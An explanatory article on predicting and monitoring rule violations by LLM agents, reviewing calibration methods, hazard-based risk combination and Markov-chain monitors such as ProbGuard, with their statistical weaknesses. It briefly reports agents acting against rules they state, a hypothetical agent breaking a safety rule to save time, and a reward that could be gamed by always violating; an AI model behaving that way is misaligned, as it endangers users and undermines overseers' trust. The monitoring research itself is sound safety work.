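Token probabilities are available to anyone who runs the model, and some companies provide them to customers. People often summarize them using entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) found that low average entropy predicted success better than stated confidence did in three environments, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.81 compared with 0.46 to 0.58. But entropy can also be high because there are several good ways to phrase the same action. Changing the model can also change how well entropy predicts success. After further training, entropy's AUROC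 fell to 0.399 in one environment and 0.430 in another, so low entropy had become a sign of failure.

Software can also sample the next action several times without carrying any of them out. The share of samples that leave the stove on is a rough estimate of the risk at this step, like the one Huang and colleagues made for chatbot answers. The usual measure is agreement among the samples, which is less useful for safety because ten samples that all leave the stove on agree perfectly. Sampling also adds computation, since ten samples at each of 50 steps require 500 generations. Lin and colleagues point out that resampling whole runs may be impossible if the agent sends messages or deletes files.

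*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) reports that models acting as agents often take actions they judge to be unsafe, so an agent's statement that it will follow a rule is weak evidence that it will. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, did better. Probes trained on three models while they judged safety still separated safe from unsafe cases better than chance when the models were choosing actions, although the probes' thresholds needed adjusting.

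*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) sensibly treats the model's stated confidence as one input among several and uses observed outcomes to determine how much weight it gets. It combines stated confidence with the memory's age, source and consistency with other memories to estimate the probability that a remembered fact, such as a recipient's address, is wrong. It then converts this into the probability that the action's preconditions don't hold.

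### Combining signals from a whole run

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, apply the same idea to token probabilities. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), predicts whether a finished run succeeded:

1. Record the probabilities of the tokens that the model chose at each step, and of the leading alternatives.
2. Summarise each step with statistics such as the average probability and how much it fluctuates from token to token.
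3. Turn these into 48 features of the run. Nineteen describe how confidence changes between steps, 14 describe the first and last steps, 10 describe stability within steps, and 5 describe the number of steps and tokens.
4. Compute $\hat p = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x + b)})$, where $x$ contains the features, and the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from fitting the formula to runs with known outcomes.

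The last step is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Zhang and colleagues chose it because they had only 165 to 500 labelled runs per benchmark. In their tests with 100 to 400 runs, neural networks had larger and more erratic errors. The table shows results for a version of HTC that drops unneeded features.

| Benchmark | Type of task | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
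| SimpleQA | Factual questions | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.752 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several documents | 0.082 | 0.182 | 0.729 |
| StrategyQA | Questions with implicit reasoning steps | 0.055 | 0.136 | 0.665 |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.816 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.102 | 0.213 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad academic knowledge | 0.059 | 0.117 | 0.749 |
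| HLE | Very hard expert questions | 0.031 | 0.090 | 0.644 |
| GAIA | Web research and tool use | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |

Stated confidence had a much larger ECE than HTC on the three benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues compare in detail: 0.121 on SimpleQA, 0.454 on GPQA and 0.656 on HLE. This comparison favours HTC, which had learned from labelled runs. Temperature scaling is a fairer comparison because it also uses labelled runs, to fit one number that makes all forecasts more or less extreme. It still had an ECE of 0.436 on HLE when applied to the token probabilities of the last step. Temperature scaling normally can't move a forecast across 50%, so it can't turn high confidence into a forecast of 10%, whereas HTC can because of its constant $b$.

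HTC's low ECE on HLE is therefore little evidence of its ability to spot failures. Its AUROC there was 0.644, compared with 0.628 for the scaled last-step probabilities. Its Brier score of 0.090 is what a constant forecast of 10% would get if the agent answered 10% of the questions correctly. AUROC improved more on SimpleQA (from 0.699 to 0.752) and GPQA (from 0.649 to 0.706).

Zhang and colleagues also tested calibrators on benchmarks other than the ones used to fit them. A calibrator fitted to SimpleQA worked slightly better on HotpotQA than one fitted to HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.070 instead of 0.082. A calibrator fitted to MMLU-Pro ranked HLE runs as well as HLE's own calibrator did, but its ECE was 0.504 instead of 0.031. When they fitted HTC to seven benchmarks together and tested it on GAIA, its ECE was 0.118, better than the 0.142 from fitting it to GAIA. However, its Brier score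 was 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

A developer who moves a calibrator to a new kind of task will therefore probably need outcomes from that task, if only to set the overall level of the forecasts. HTC's features include the last step, so its forecast is available only after the run is over. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same features could be computed for unfinished runs. Without that change, a version trained on violations could be used to choose which finished runs a person should review, but it could not prevent a violation.

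### Training the agent on the eventual outcome

Hathidara's study, published in October 2026, trains the agent to make better forecasts. At each step, Qwen2.5-7B writes an action and a probability $c$ that the current run will succeed. The agent attempts each task several times, and every step gets its run's final result as a label, $Y = 1$ for success and $Y = 0$ for failure. The reward for the forecast is

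$$1 - (c - Y)^2.$$

This is the Brier score turned into a reward, so an honest forecast earns the most on average. If runs succeed 30% of the time from a certain point, a forecast of 30% earns 0.79 on average and a forecast of 80% earns 0.54. Training then makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely. Earlier methods rewarded confidence that matched whether the current step or answer was correct. Hathidara uses the final result because a long task can have many correct next steps, and a correct step may not lead to success.

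The first experiments used recorded runs in ALFWorld, TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The last two columns of the table show how much of the AUROC the step number and output length could explain.

| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | Step number and output length only | After training, with their effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
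| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

Training clearly added information, but in ALFWorld and TextWorld, step number and output length together ranked steps better than the agent's confidence did. The WebShop figures are based on only about 20 successes.

Hathidara then trained the agent on new runs in ALFWorld, with four variants of the reward. The ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. It succeeded in about 20% of runs, but failed runs are longer, so only about 5% of steps belonged to successful runs. The Brier scores after training were 0.044 to 0.054. Always forecasting the success rate per step that Hathidara reports (4.6% to 5.7%) would give the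 same range.

After training, the forecasts were more informative at the start of a run, where the step number is no help. In the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Of the 10% of these steps where the agent was most confident, 56% to 66% belonged to successful runs, up from 49%. The improvement came from the agent recognising hard tasks sooner. Hathidara found that the forecasts were no better than before training at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. In TextWorld they did improve in the first few steps, but Hathidara could not tell whether this was because of the reward for accurate forecasts or because the agent wrote its confidence in the required format more consistently. A household agent with forecasts like these might predict that it is more likely to forget the stove on evenings with an errand, but not whether it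 will forget tonight.

### An agent can succeed by breaking a rule

HTC and Hathidara's method both predict task success. Suppose the household agent completes its task on 80 of 100 evenings and breaks the stove rule on 12 of those, because leaving the stove on saves time. It also breaks the rule on 1 of the 20 evenings when it fails. A perfect forecaster of success would flag the 20 failures, which contain 1 of the 13 violations, and assign full confidence to the 80 successes, which contain the other 12.

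In principle, both methods could use violations as the label instead, but the rarity of violations would be an obstacle for Hathidara's method. The agent attempted each ALFWorld task six times during training, and if violations occur in 1% of runs, about 94% of these groups of six attempts contain none. Training would also need a separate penalty for violations, because an agent could get the maximum reward by always breaking the rule and forecasting that it will. If an agent breaks the rule with probability $p$ and forecasts $p$, its average reward is $1 - p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is 0 or 1.

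### Why calibrated steps don't give a calibrated run

A developer who obtains calibrated violation probabilities for every step can combine them by multiplying the chances of no violation only if the steps are independent.

Consider an agent that makes two payments and has a 10% chance of breaking the payment limit each time. If the payments are independent, the chance of at least one violation is $1 - 0.9^2$, or 19%. But the agent may have misread the limit, in which case it is likely to break it both times. For two steps with violation probabilities $v_1$ and $v_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between the violations, the risk for the run is

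$$1 - (1-v_1)(1-v_2) - \rho\sqrt{v_1(1-v_1)\,v_2(1-v_2)}.$$

With 10% at both steps, this is $0.19 - 0.09\rho$. The table shows what would happen in 100 runs on average.

| Relation between the steps | Violation at both | Only at the first | Only at the second | At neither | Risk for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 19% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 85.5 | 14.5% |
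| Violations always coincide | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 10% |
| Violations exclude each other | 0 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 20% |

A forecast of 10% at each step is perfectly calibrated in all four rows, so you can't tell from the step forecasts which row applies. Violations can exclude each other when the harm can happen only once, such as deleting a particular database.

The run's risk is at least the largest risk at any one step and at most the sum of the risks, so the range widens with the number of steps. For 50 steps with a 1% risk each, the run's risk could be anywhere from 1% to 50%. If the steps were independent, it would be 39%. A developer who doesn't know how the steps depend on each other can use the sum as a safe upper limit, provided the risk estimate for each step is correct.

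### The hazard

There is an exact way to multiply. Let $V_t = 1$ if a violation happens at step $t$. The hazard $\lambda_t$ is the probability of a violation at step $t$, given that none has happened before:

$$\lambda_t = \Pr(V_t = 1 \mid V_1 = \dots = V_{t-1} = 0).$$

The probability that a run of $T$ steps contains no violation is then

$$\Pr(\text{no violation}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - \lambda_t),$$

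however the steps depend on each other. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, 90 of 100 runs get through the first payment without a violation, and 4.5 of those 90 have one at the second. The hazard at the second payment is therefore 5%, not 10%, and $0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$ gives the correct risk of 14.5%.

To estimate the hazard at step 20, a tester takes the runs with no violation in the first 19 steps and calculates what fraction have one at step 20. If the hazard is 5% at every step, only about 377 of 1,000 runs will reach step 20 without a violation. If it is 0.1%, about 981 will, but only about one of them should have a violation at step 20. When violations are rare, the tester therefore has to pool similar steps or assume a pattern in how the hazard changes.

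### Repairable errors and permanent violations

The product formula suits violations better than ordinary mistakes. It gives the probability that nothing goes wrong in a run, but an agent can often make a mistake and still complete the task. For example, an agent that opens the wrong cupboard can close it and open the right one.

Lin and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld, where a planning program can calculate the shortest way to finish the task from any point. They counted a step as an error if it made the remaining plan longer. After Qwen's first error in a run, the remaining plan returned to its length before the error about 60% of the time, but only 10% of the runs with an error succeeded. Their counts also imply that about a fifth of the runs without an error failed, presumably because the agent used up its 50 steps without making enough progress. Succeeding at the task is therefore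 different from completing a run without errors.

A violation still counts even if the household agent turns off the stove afterwards. The run is free of violations only if every step is, so the product of $1 - \lambda_t$ is exactly the probability that the owner wants. The exception is a rule about the final state, such as "the stove must be off when the run ends". The agent can fix a problem at any time before then, so only the state at the end of the run counts.

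### How strongly steps depend on each other in practice

Lin and colleagues also used the ALFWorld errors to measure dependence between steps. Qwen3.5-9B completed 512 runs of 134 games, playing most of the games several times. Assuming that the steps were independent overstated the chance of at least one error. Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps gave a 49% chance of no error in the first 20 steps, but the actual figure was 62%. At 50 steps, which only the longer runs reached, the product was 14% and the actual figure was 27%.

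The correlation behind these gaps looks tiny. Lin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.079 for Qwen between succeeding at a step and having made no earlier errors. When they compared only attempts at the same game, it fell to 0.035, with an interval that barely excluded zero. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.021, and its interval included zero. Under stricter definitions of a correct step, such as requiring progress, the correlations within a game ranged from 0.18 to 0.40 for the two models.

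Weak correlations between steps matter because their effect builds up over many steps. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 19% risk of a violation at each step and the other half have a 1% risk, and that steps are independent within a task. The average risk per step is 10%, and the correlation between any two steps is only 0.09. Over 20 steps, a calculation that ignores the difference between tasks gives an 88% risk of at least one violation, but the true average is 58%. Part of the dependence in ALFWorld probably also comes from differences between tasks, since the correlation shrank by more than half within games. A forecaster who can recognise the riskier tasks can remove this part of the dependence by giving them higher probabilities.

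These measurements are of errors in a simulated household, and the dependence between violations could be stronger, weaker or negative. If it is usually positive, combining per-step risks as though they were independent will overestimate how dangerous agents are, which is safer than underestimating it.

Poor step forecasts can easily matter more than correlation between steps. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues had an agent answer chains of four unrelated questions and multiplied its stated confidences to get a forecast for each chain. The ECE grew from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence about single answers had about ten times as much effect as the correlation. Forecasts of violations could go wrong in the same way. If an agent reports a 0.5% risk at each step when the true risk is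 1%, it would put the risk over 50 steps at 22% instead of 39%.

A monitor can also use the run's history so far to estimate the hazard at the next step, but that estimate isn't enough to decide whether to intervene. When the household agent walks out with the stove on, the chance that it breaks the ten-minute rule at the next step is close to zero, even though the risk for the whole run has just risen sharply. To estimate that risk, the monitor has to account for what the agent might do over the next ten minutes, including turning back. Markov-chain monitors do this with a simplified model of the agent's behaviour.

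## Predicting violations from a learned model of the agent's behaviour

A Markov chain describes a run as a series of jumps between a limited number of states, where the probability of each jump depends only on the current state. Estimates of these probabilities can be used to calculate the chance that a run will eventually reach an unsafe state. ProbGuard, the monitor from the dinner example, works this way. Wang and Sun (2025) described the first version in *Pro2Guard*, and Wang and colleagues revised it in their 2026 paper.

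### From recorded runs to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Record runs of the agent, with tasks and surroundings drawn at random.
2. Reduce each moment of a run to the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, called predicates. For a rule against microwaving metal, two predicates are enough: whether the fork is in the microwave, and whether the microwave is on. Each combination of answers is a state.
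3. Count how often each state follows each other state. Add a small constant to the count of every permitted transition, then divide by the total for the state where the transition starts.
4. Calculate, for every state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe one.
5. During a new run, look up the current state, and intervene if the probability of staying safe is below a threshold.

The developer specifies the permitted transitions, ruling out impossible ones such as a broken cup becoming whole. The intervention can be a request for the user's approval, a prompt that explains the danger and asks the model to reconsider, or a preset action such as stopping the run. The 2025 paper sets a maximum risk, which is equivalent to setting a minimum probability of staying safe. For example, a 10% limit on risk is a 90% threshold for safety.

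In the fork example, Wang and Sun estimate the risk at 4% when the run starts and 34% once the fork is in the microwave. With a limit of 5%, the monitor intervenes then, before the agent switches the microwave on. A rule that checks only for the forbidden combination would react too late, once the microwave was on.

The number of states is finite, so step 4 can happen in advance. Looking up stored probabilities took 5 to 28 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 430 for calculating them during the run.

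### A chain for the stove

Suppose an owner records 76 dinners and counts these transitions:

| From | To | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove on, in kitchen | Finished safely | 70 | 0.7 |
| Stove on, in kitchen | Stove on, away | 30 | 0.3 |
| Stove on, away | Stove on, in kitchen | 24 | 0.8 |
| Stove on, away | Unsafe (away for more than ten minutes) | 6 | 0.2 |

Let $r_K$ be the risk of a violation when the agent is in the kitchen and $r_A$ the risk when it is away. From the kitchen, the agent can reach the unsafe state only by leaving first. Once away, it either stays out too long or comes back and faces the kitchen risk again:

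$$r_K = 0.3\,r_A, \qquad r_A = 0.2 + 0.8\,r_K.$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $r_A = 0.2/0.76$, or 26.3%, so $r_K$ is 7.9%. The risk more than triples when the agent walks out, even though it will probably return.

For larger chains, the same calculation in matrix form is $\mathbf r = (I-Q)^{-1}\mathbf b$, where $Q$ contains the transition probabilities between unfinished states and $\mathbf b$ contains each unfinished state's probability of moving directly to the unsafe state. Lin and colleagues give this formula for the probability of reaching success, and add that the same algebra yields the expected time to failure.

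The 7.9% is also the observed violation rate, 6 violations in 76 dinners. If the counts are unsmoothed and the runs are complete and all begin in the same state, the chain's forecast at the start always equals the observed rate. The owner could therefore make a forecast before the run by counting past violations, without building the chain. The chain adds a forecast for each later state.

That forecast can be very uncertain. The 0.2 comes from 6 of 30 departures, and its 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 7.7% to 38.6%. If $u$ is the probability of moving from "away" to "unsafe" and the other estimates are exact, then

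$$r_A = \frac{u}{0.7 + 0.3u},$$

so the risk after a departure could be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. The monitor displays 26.3% without this range.

### How smoothing inflates rare risks

If a transition never occurs in the recorded runs, its estimated probability is zero, and the chain may imply that a violation is impossible. Laplace smoothing avoids this by adding a constant, which is one in ProbGuard, to the count of every permitted transition.

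In the stove chain, with only the four transitions in the table permitted, adding one to each count raises the risk after a departure from 26.3% to 28.7%. The change is small because violations are common. Now suppose a more careful agent stays out too long on only 1 departure in 1,000. Thirty recorded departures will probably include no violation, and smoothing turns 0 of 30 into

$$\frac{0+1}{30+2} = 3.1\%.$$

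The chain then gives a risk of 4.4% after a departure, but the true risk is 0.14%. Adding 0.1 instead of one would have given a transition probability of 0.33%, and adding 0.01 would have given 0.03%. For violations missing from the data, the forecast depends mostly on the constant the developer chose to add.

The error also grows with the number of states in a run. If 30 clean runs each pass through the same ten states, and every state has one permitted transition to the next and one to an unsafe state, the smoothed chain puts the risk of a run at $1-(31/32)^{10}$, or 27%. That is nearly three times the 95% upper bound of 9.5% obtained by counting the 30 clean runs.

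States that never appeared in the recordings get the most arbitrary probabilities. If such a state has two permitted successors and one is unsafe, smoothing gives the unsafe one a probability of 50%. This isn't an estimate of how often the agent will break the rule, although a developer may prefer an alarm that errs towards caution in an unfamiliar situation.

### How many runs a chain needs

Wang and colleagues learned each model from 30 recorded runs. Their paper also derives a PAC guarantee, which bounds the error at a stated confidence level. The uniform version of this guarantee covers many safety properties at once, but in the household domain it requires between 530 and 100,000 runs, so the models in the experiments don't have it.

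One reason for these large numbers is that the guarantee needs enough visits to every state. If $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error in each transition probability and $\hat a$ is the observed share closest to one half, a state needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{\delta'}\right)\left[\frac14 - \left(\left|\tfrac12 - \hat a\right| - \tfrac23\varepsilon\right)^2\right]$$

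visits, where $\delta'$ is the permitted chance of a larger error divided by the number of states. Wang and Sun work through a chain of ten states with an error of 5 percentage points, 99% confidence and $\hat a = 0.2$. A state with 400 recorded visits would need about 1,087.

For the stove chain, limiting the error to 10 points with 95% confidence takes about 199 visits to "away", and the owner has 30. At the observed rate of departures, that many visits would take about 500 dinners. Most of those dinners would add little because the agent would not leave the kitchen during them.

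Small errors in a model's transition probabilities can produce a large error in the calculated risk when the agent repeats a step many times. Suppose an agent stirring a pot has a 98% chance at each step of continuing to stir, a 1% chance of finishing safely and a 1% chance of starting a fire. Its overall risk of starting a fire is 50%. If the developer estimates the chance of finishing safely as 1.5% and the chance of starting a fire as 0.5%, each estimate is wrong by only half a percentage point, but the calculated risk falls to 25%.

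The appendix to the 2026 paper handles this with a conditioning number, $B$, which is an upper bound on how much the chain can magnify errors in its transitions. Keeping the final error below $\varepsilon$ requires transitions accurate to within $\varepsilon/B$. The required number of visits grows at least as fast as the square of $B$, so a chain that magnifies errors ten times as much needs at least a hundred times as many visits.

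Someone who needs only the risk at the start of a run can avoid most of this. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) estimates the probability of satisfying a property in a Markov chain by applying Hoeffding's inequality to runs of a fixed length, with a separate error term for what could happen after the runs are cut off. If the agent has a step limit and every run is complete, that second error disappears, and 185 runs are enough to estimate the probability within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. With 30 runs, the margin is 25 points.

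### What the states leave out

The guarantee assumes that a Markov chain over the chosen states describes the agent. More data cannot fix a bad choice of states, as two sets of 76 dinners with identical transition counts show.

In the first set, the agent never leaves the kitchen in 46 runs, leaves once and returns in 24, and leaves once and stays out too long in 6. In the second, it never leaves in 70 runs, and in the other 6 it leaves five times, returning after the first four departures and staying out too long after the fifth. Both sets produce the table above, so the chain assigns every departure a risk of 26.3%. The true share of departures followed by a violation in the same run is 20% in the first set and 100% in the second.

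At the start of the run, the forecast of 7.9% is correct in both cases. A developer who checked only the overall violation rate would see no problem.

Adding a predicate for "has left before" would distinguish a first departure from a fifth. But each new predicate can double the number of states. Ten predicates allow 1,024 combinations, and after 30 runs most of them will have few visits or none. Using fewer predicates makes the counts more reliable but the description of the agent less accurate.

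Time limits raise the same problem. In the stove chain, the agent has a 20% chance of moving to "unsafe" whether it left a moment ago or nine minutes ago. The developer could split the "away" state into shorter and longer absences. Wang and Sun acknowledge that their chains cannot directly express time limits. For traffic laws, they added a predicate that records whether the vehicle has broken the law within the last 100 time frames.

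The assumption is especially doubtful for LLM agents because the model reads much of its history before each action. If the owner said at the start that the package was urgent, that sentence may still affect the agent an hour later, but no predicate about the stove records it. A developer can test whether this matters for the forecast. If departures that follow an urgent request lead to more violations than other departures from the same state, the state leaves out useful information.

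Wang and Sun also learn a separate chain for each task or environment configuration. This keeps tasks with different risks apart, but no chain exists for a new instruction. The developer must collect more runs or reuse a chain from a similar task, in which case the forecast depends on which tasks count as similar.

### Results for a household agent

The first experiment used an LLM agent in a simulated home, on tasks selected because they could lead to unsafe behaviour. Wang and Sun compared their monitor with AgentSpec, an earlier system that enforces fixed rules and usually reacts only when a violation is imminent or has already happened. The last column of the table, a comparison that the paper doesn't make, shows the share of unsafe runs to expect if someone cancelled randomly chosen runs until the completion rate fell to the same level.

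| Response | Risk limit | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Unsafe runs with random cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | 40.6% |
| AgentSpec | – | 19.79% | 59.38% | 40.6% |
| Stop the run | 70% | 29.17% | 48.96% | 33.5% |
| Stop the run | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% | 28.1% |
| Stop the run | 30% | 5.20% | 20.31% | 13.9% |
| Stop the run | 10% | 2.60% | 10.42% | 7.1% |
| Ask the model to reconsider | 10% | 14.07% | 47.74% | 32.7% |

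At every limit, stopping runs with the monitor left fewer unsafe runs than stopping runs at random would have. The forecasts therefore contained information about which runs were dangerous, even though each model came from so few recordings.

Stopping at a 10% limit nearly eliminated unsafe runs, but only about one run in ten was completed. AgentSpec did better on both measures than stopping at limits of 50% and 70%. Asking the model to reconsider preserved many more completions, but led to more than five times as many unsafe runs as stopping at the same limit.

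In the reconsidering condition, the agent completed its task in 47.74% of runs, compared with 59.38% without a monitor. The abstract's figure of 80.4% task completion is easy to misread because it is the ratio of these two rates.

Completion is also an imperfect measure of usefulness here. If the task is to heat a fork in the microwave, completing it is a violation. The table doesn't give the number of completed runs that were unsafe, but its figures are enough to bound the share that were both complete and safe. Without a monitor, that share was at least 18.75%, since 59.38% of runs were complete and only 40.63% were unsafe. With stopping at a 10% limit, the share was at most 10.42%, so stopping also lost some safe completions. With reconsidering, it was between 33.7% and 47.7%, so it may have risen or fallen.

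The best response depends on how many completed tasks one violation outweighs. Below about 2, AgentSpec has the best total. Reconsidering is best from about 2 to about 3.1, stopping at a 30% limit from there to 3.8, and stopping at a 10% limit from 3.8 to 4. Above 4, the owner would do better not to run the agent on these tasks, because even the strictest monitor allowed one violation for every four completions. These tasks are hazardous, and ordinary chores would presumably produce fewer violations per completion.

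The paper has no results for agents that work with code, email or bank accounts. Wang and Sun left out these domains because the benchmarks for them contain less randomness, which they expect to make violations easier to predict. That expectation is untested and may not hold outside a benchmark, where users change their minds and tools return unexpected text.

### Results for a driving system

In their second experiment, Wang and Sun tested Apollo 9.0, an autonomous driving platform, in seven simulated scenarios that led to collisions or broken traffic laws. Apollo is not an LLM agent, so this experiment shows only that the method can work on another kind of system with variable behaviour.

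| Risk limit | Violations preceded by an alarm | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 of 7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds |
| 50% | 7 of 7 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds |
| 70% | 1 of 7 | 0.35 seconds |

An alarm 0.01 seconds before a violation counts as a successful prediction in this table, although that leaves no time to do anything useful. Because every scenario ended in a violation, an alarm that was always on would also have scored 7 of 7.

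The paper lists the collision risk in three typical states of a scenario where the car turns left at an intersection. The risk is 47.15% when no vehicle with right of way is ahead and the car is almost stationary, 41.58% when the car is moving on a clear road, and 56.78% when it is moving towards a vehicle with right of way. All three exceed 30%, so a 30% limit triggers the alarm in every state. The early warning of 23.87 seconds in this scenario may therefore reflect little more than a limit set below the risk ordinarily forecast. With a 50% limit, only the third state triggers the alarm, and the warning time falls to 1.76 seconds.

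Wang and Sun suggest that hidden objects could explain the high risk for a nearly stationary car, and that confident movement on a clear road may reduce the danger. But a difference of less than six percentage points between two states could easily be due to chance. If 30 runs went through a state with a true risk of 45%, the standard error of the observed rate would be about 9 points. Learning from recordings of scenarios that tend to end badly would also raise the forecasts in every state.

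### Are the forecasts calibrated?

The 2026 paper describes its probabilities as well calibrated, but it doesn't compare them with how often violations followed. It reports unsafe runs, completions, warning times and false alarms.

The reported false-alarm rates of 0%, 75% and 100% come from driving runs selected because they were safe. These rates cannot show whether the forecasts are calibrated, because they measure how many safe runs had an alarm, whereas calibration depends on how many runs with a given forecast contained a violation.

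A calibrated monitor can have a higher false-alarm rate than a miscalibrated one. Suppose a monitor assigns each of 100 runs a 30% risk of violation, and 30 of them do end in a violation. Its forecasts are calibrated, but if it raises an alarm whenever the risk exceeds 10%, all 70 safe runs trigger alarms, and the false-alarm rate is 100%. A second monitor that assigns each run a 1% risk raises no false alarms at the same threshold, though its forecasts are too low by a factor of 30.

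Adding the detection rate doesn't solve the problem because, as with a judge's flags, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common violations are. Suppose every run with a violation triggers an alarm, and so do 75% of safe runs. Then 57% of alarms are followed by a violation if half of all runs contain one, but only 1.3% are if one run in 100 does. When researchers choose the safe and unsafe runs separately, their choice determines the violation rate, so the experiment doesn't show the rate in ordinary use.

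There are three reasons to expect the forecasts to be miscalibrated. Smoothing raises the estimates of rare risks, a model learned from hazardous scenarios will usually overstate the risk in everyday ones, and leaving out history can make forecasts too high or too low. The household results show that the monitor separates dangerous runs from safe ones to some degree. But multiplying every forecast and limit by the same number would leave all the interventions unchanged, so the results are compatible with probabilities several times too high.

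### Setting the alarm threshold from costs

Users of ProbGuard choose the threshold themselves. A forecast of the risk without intervention makes it possible to derive the threshold from costs. Let $p$ be that risk, $H$ the harm from a violation, $c$ the cost of an intervention and $e$ its effectiveness, meaning the share of violations that it prevents. Then the expected costs are

$$\text{continue: } pH, \qquad \text{intervene: } c + (1-e)\,pH.$$

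Intervening is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{c}{eH}.$$

Suppose a warning causes 1 unit of harm through delay and annoyance, a violation causes 50, and a warning prevents 65% of violations. The threshold for issuing a warning is then a violation risk of $1/(0.65 \times 50)$, or about 3.1%. At a risk of 2%, the expected harm is 1 unit without a warning and 1.35 with one. At 10%, it is 5 units without a warning and 2.75 with one.

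The 65% is close to the reduction from reconsidering in the household experiment, where unsafe runs fell from 40.63% to 14.07%. That reduction includes any violations the monitor never flagged, so it is a reasonable first guess at the effect of one warning rather than an exact measure.

Picking a threshold without a calculation still implies a judgement about how much worse a violation is than a warning. With the same effectiveness, a 10% threshold is correct only if a violation is about 15 times as bad as a warning. If a violation is 50 times as bad, the monitor warns too rarely.

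Under this formula, miscalibration matters when it moves the estimated risk across the 3.1% threshold. For the agent that breaks the stove rule on 26.3% of departures, the whole uncertainty range of 11% to 47% lies above the threshold, so a better estimate wouldn't change the decision. For the careful agent, smoothing raised the estimated risk from 0.14% to 4.4%, which is enough to trigger a warning every time it left the kitchen. Each warning would have a cost of 1 unit and prevent about 0.05 units of harm.

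Different interventions have different thresholds. Suppose that stopping the run costs 10 units and prevents 94% of violations. Compared with doing nothing, it pays off above 21%. But the owner can also send a warning, and stopping is better than a warning only when its extra effectiveness justifies the 9 extra units:

$$p > \frac{10-1}{(0.94-0.65)\times 50} \approx 62\%.$$

The owner should therefore do nothing below 3.1%, warn between 3.1% and 62%, and stop the run above 62%. A monitor with only one threshold and one response would be too harsh in some cases or too lenient in others.

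### Why equal risks can call for different responses

The effectiveness of an intervention can change during a run. Suppose two household agents each have a 10% risk of a violation. One is at the kitchen door, where a warning prevents 65% of violations. The other has left the house and is locked out. Warning this agent prevents perhaps 1% of violations, so the expected benefit is 0.05 units, far too small to justify the warning. Using a remote shut-off valve for the gas might be worthwhile instead.

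Lin and colleagues express this difference as the intervention advantage, a quantity they take from earlier work:

$$A_i(h) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{do}(i), h] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue}, h].$$

Here $U$ is the utility of the outcome, $h$ the history of the run and $i$ a possible intervention. With the costs above, the advantage of a warning is $epH - c$, which is 2.25 for the agent at the door and −0.95 for the one outside. The owner should choose the intervention with the greatest advantage, or none if all are negative.

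A fixed risk threshold gives the same answer only if the advantage always rises with the risk. Lin and colleagues trace the threshold rule to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. The rule works there because the penalty for declining is the same in every case. They point out that agents' decisions are less uniform. Opening the wrong file is easy to undo, while sending an email to the wrong recipient may not be, and two runs with the same probability of failure can differ in whether a quick question would still help.

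The possibility of waiting also matters. At the start of the dinner, the stove chain gives a risk of 7.9%, which is above the 3.1% threshold, so the simple rule says to warn the agent immediately. Assume that the owner can give one warning and that it prevents 65% of violations in the rest of the run:

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never warn | 3.9 |
| Warn at the start | 2.4 |
| Warn when the agent first leaves | 1.7 |

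Waiting is best because 70% of runs end safely without any departure, so the owner avoids an unnecessary warning in those runs. The threshold formula compares warning now with never warning and leaves out the option to warn later.

Waiting is useful only while the intervention would still work. If leaving the kitchen locked the agent out, a warning when it first left would come too late, so the owner should warn at the start. Lin and colleagues therefore treat the decision to ask for help as an optimal-stopping problem, in which waiting provides more information but risks an irreversible action.

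A monitor that uses intervention advantage needs estimates of both $p$ and $e$, but ProbGuard's chain can supply only $p$, because the recorded runs show what happens when the agent continues and contain no warnings. To estimate $e$, a developer could warn the agent in a random half of the runs that reach a given state and compare the violation rates. Every state and every type of intervention would need its own comparison, so the already scarce visits to each state would have to be divided among the types of intervention.

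## Checking predicted probabilities against what happened

Wang and Sun counted the violations that remained when their monitor was running. That count doesn't show whether 30% of the runs with a 30% forecast would have ended in a violation. To find out, a tester has to record forecasts and compare them with what happened. The same procedure works for any forecaster, from a Markov chain to an agent's stated confidence:

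1. Before the runs start, choose the checkpoints by a rule that doesn't depend on the forecasts, such as every fifth step.
2. Record a forecast at each checkpoint without acting on it.
3. Have a person or program that can't see the forecasts decide which runs contain a violation.
4. Draw a reliability diagram. Sort the forecasts into bins and plot the share of violations in each bin against the bin's average forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal.
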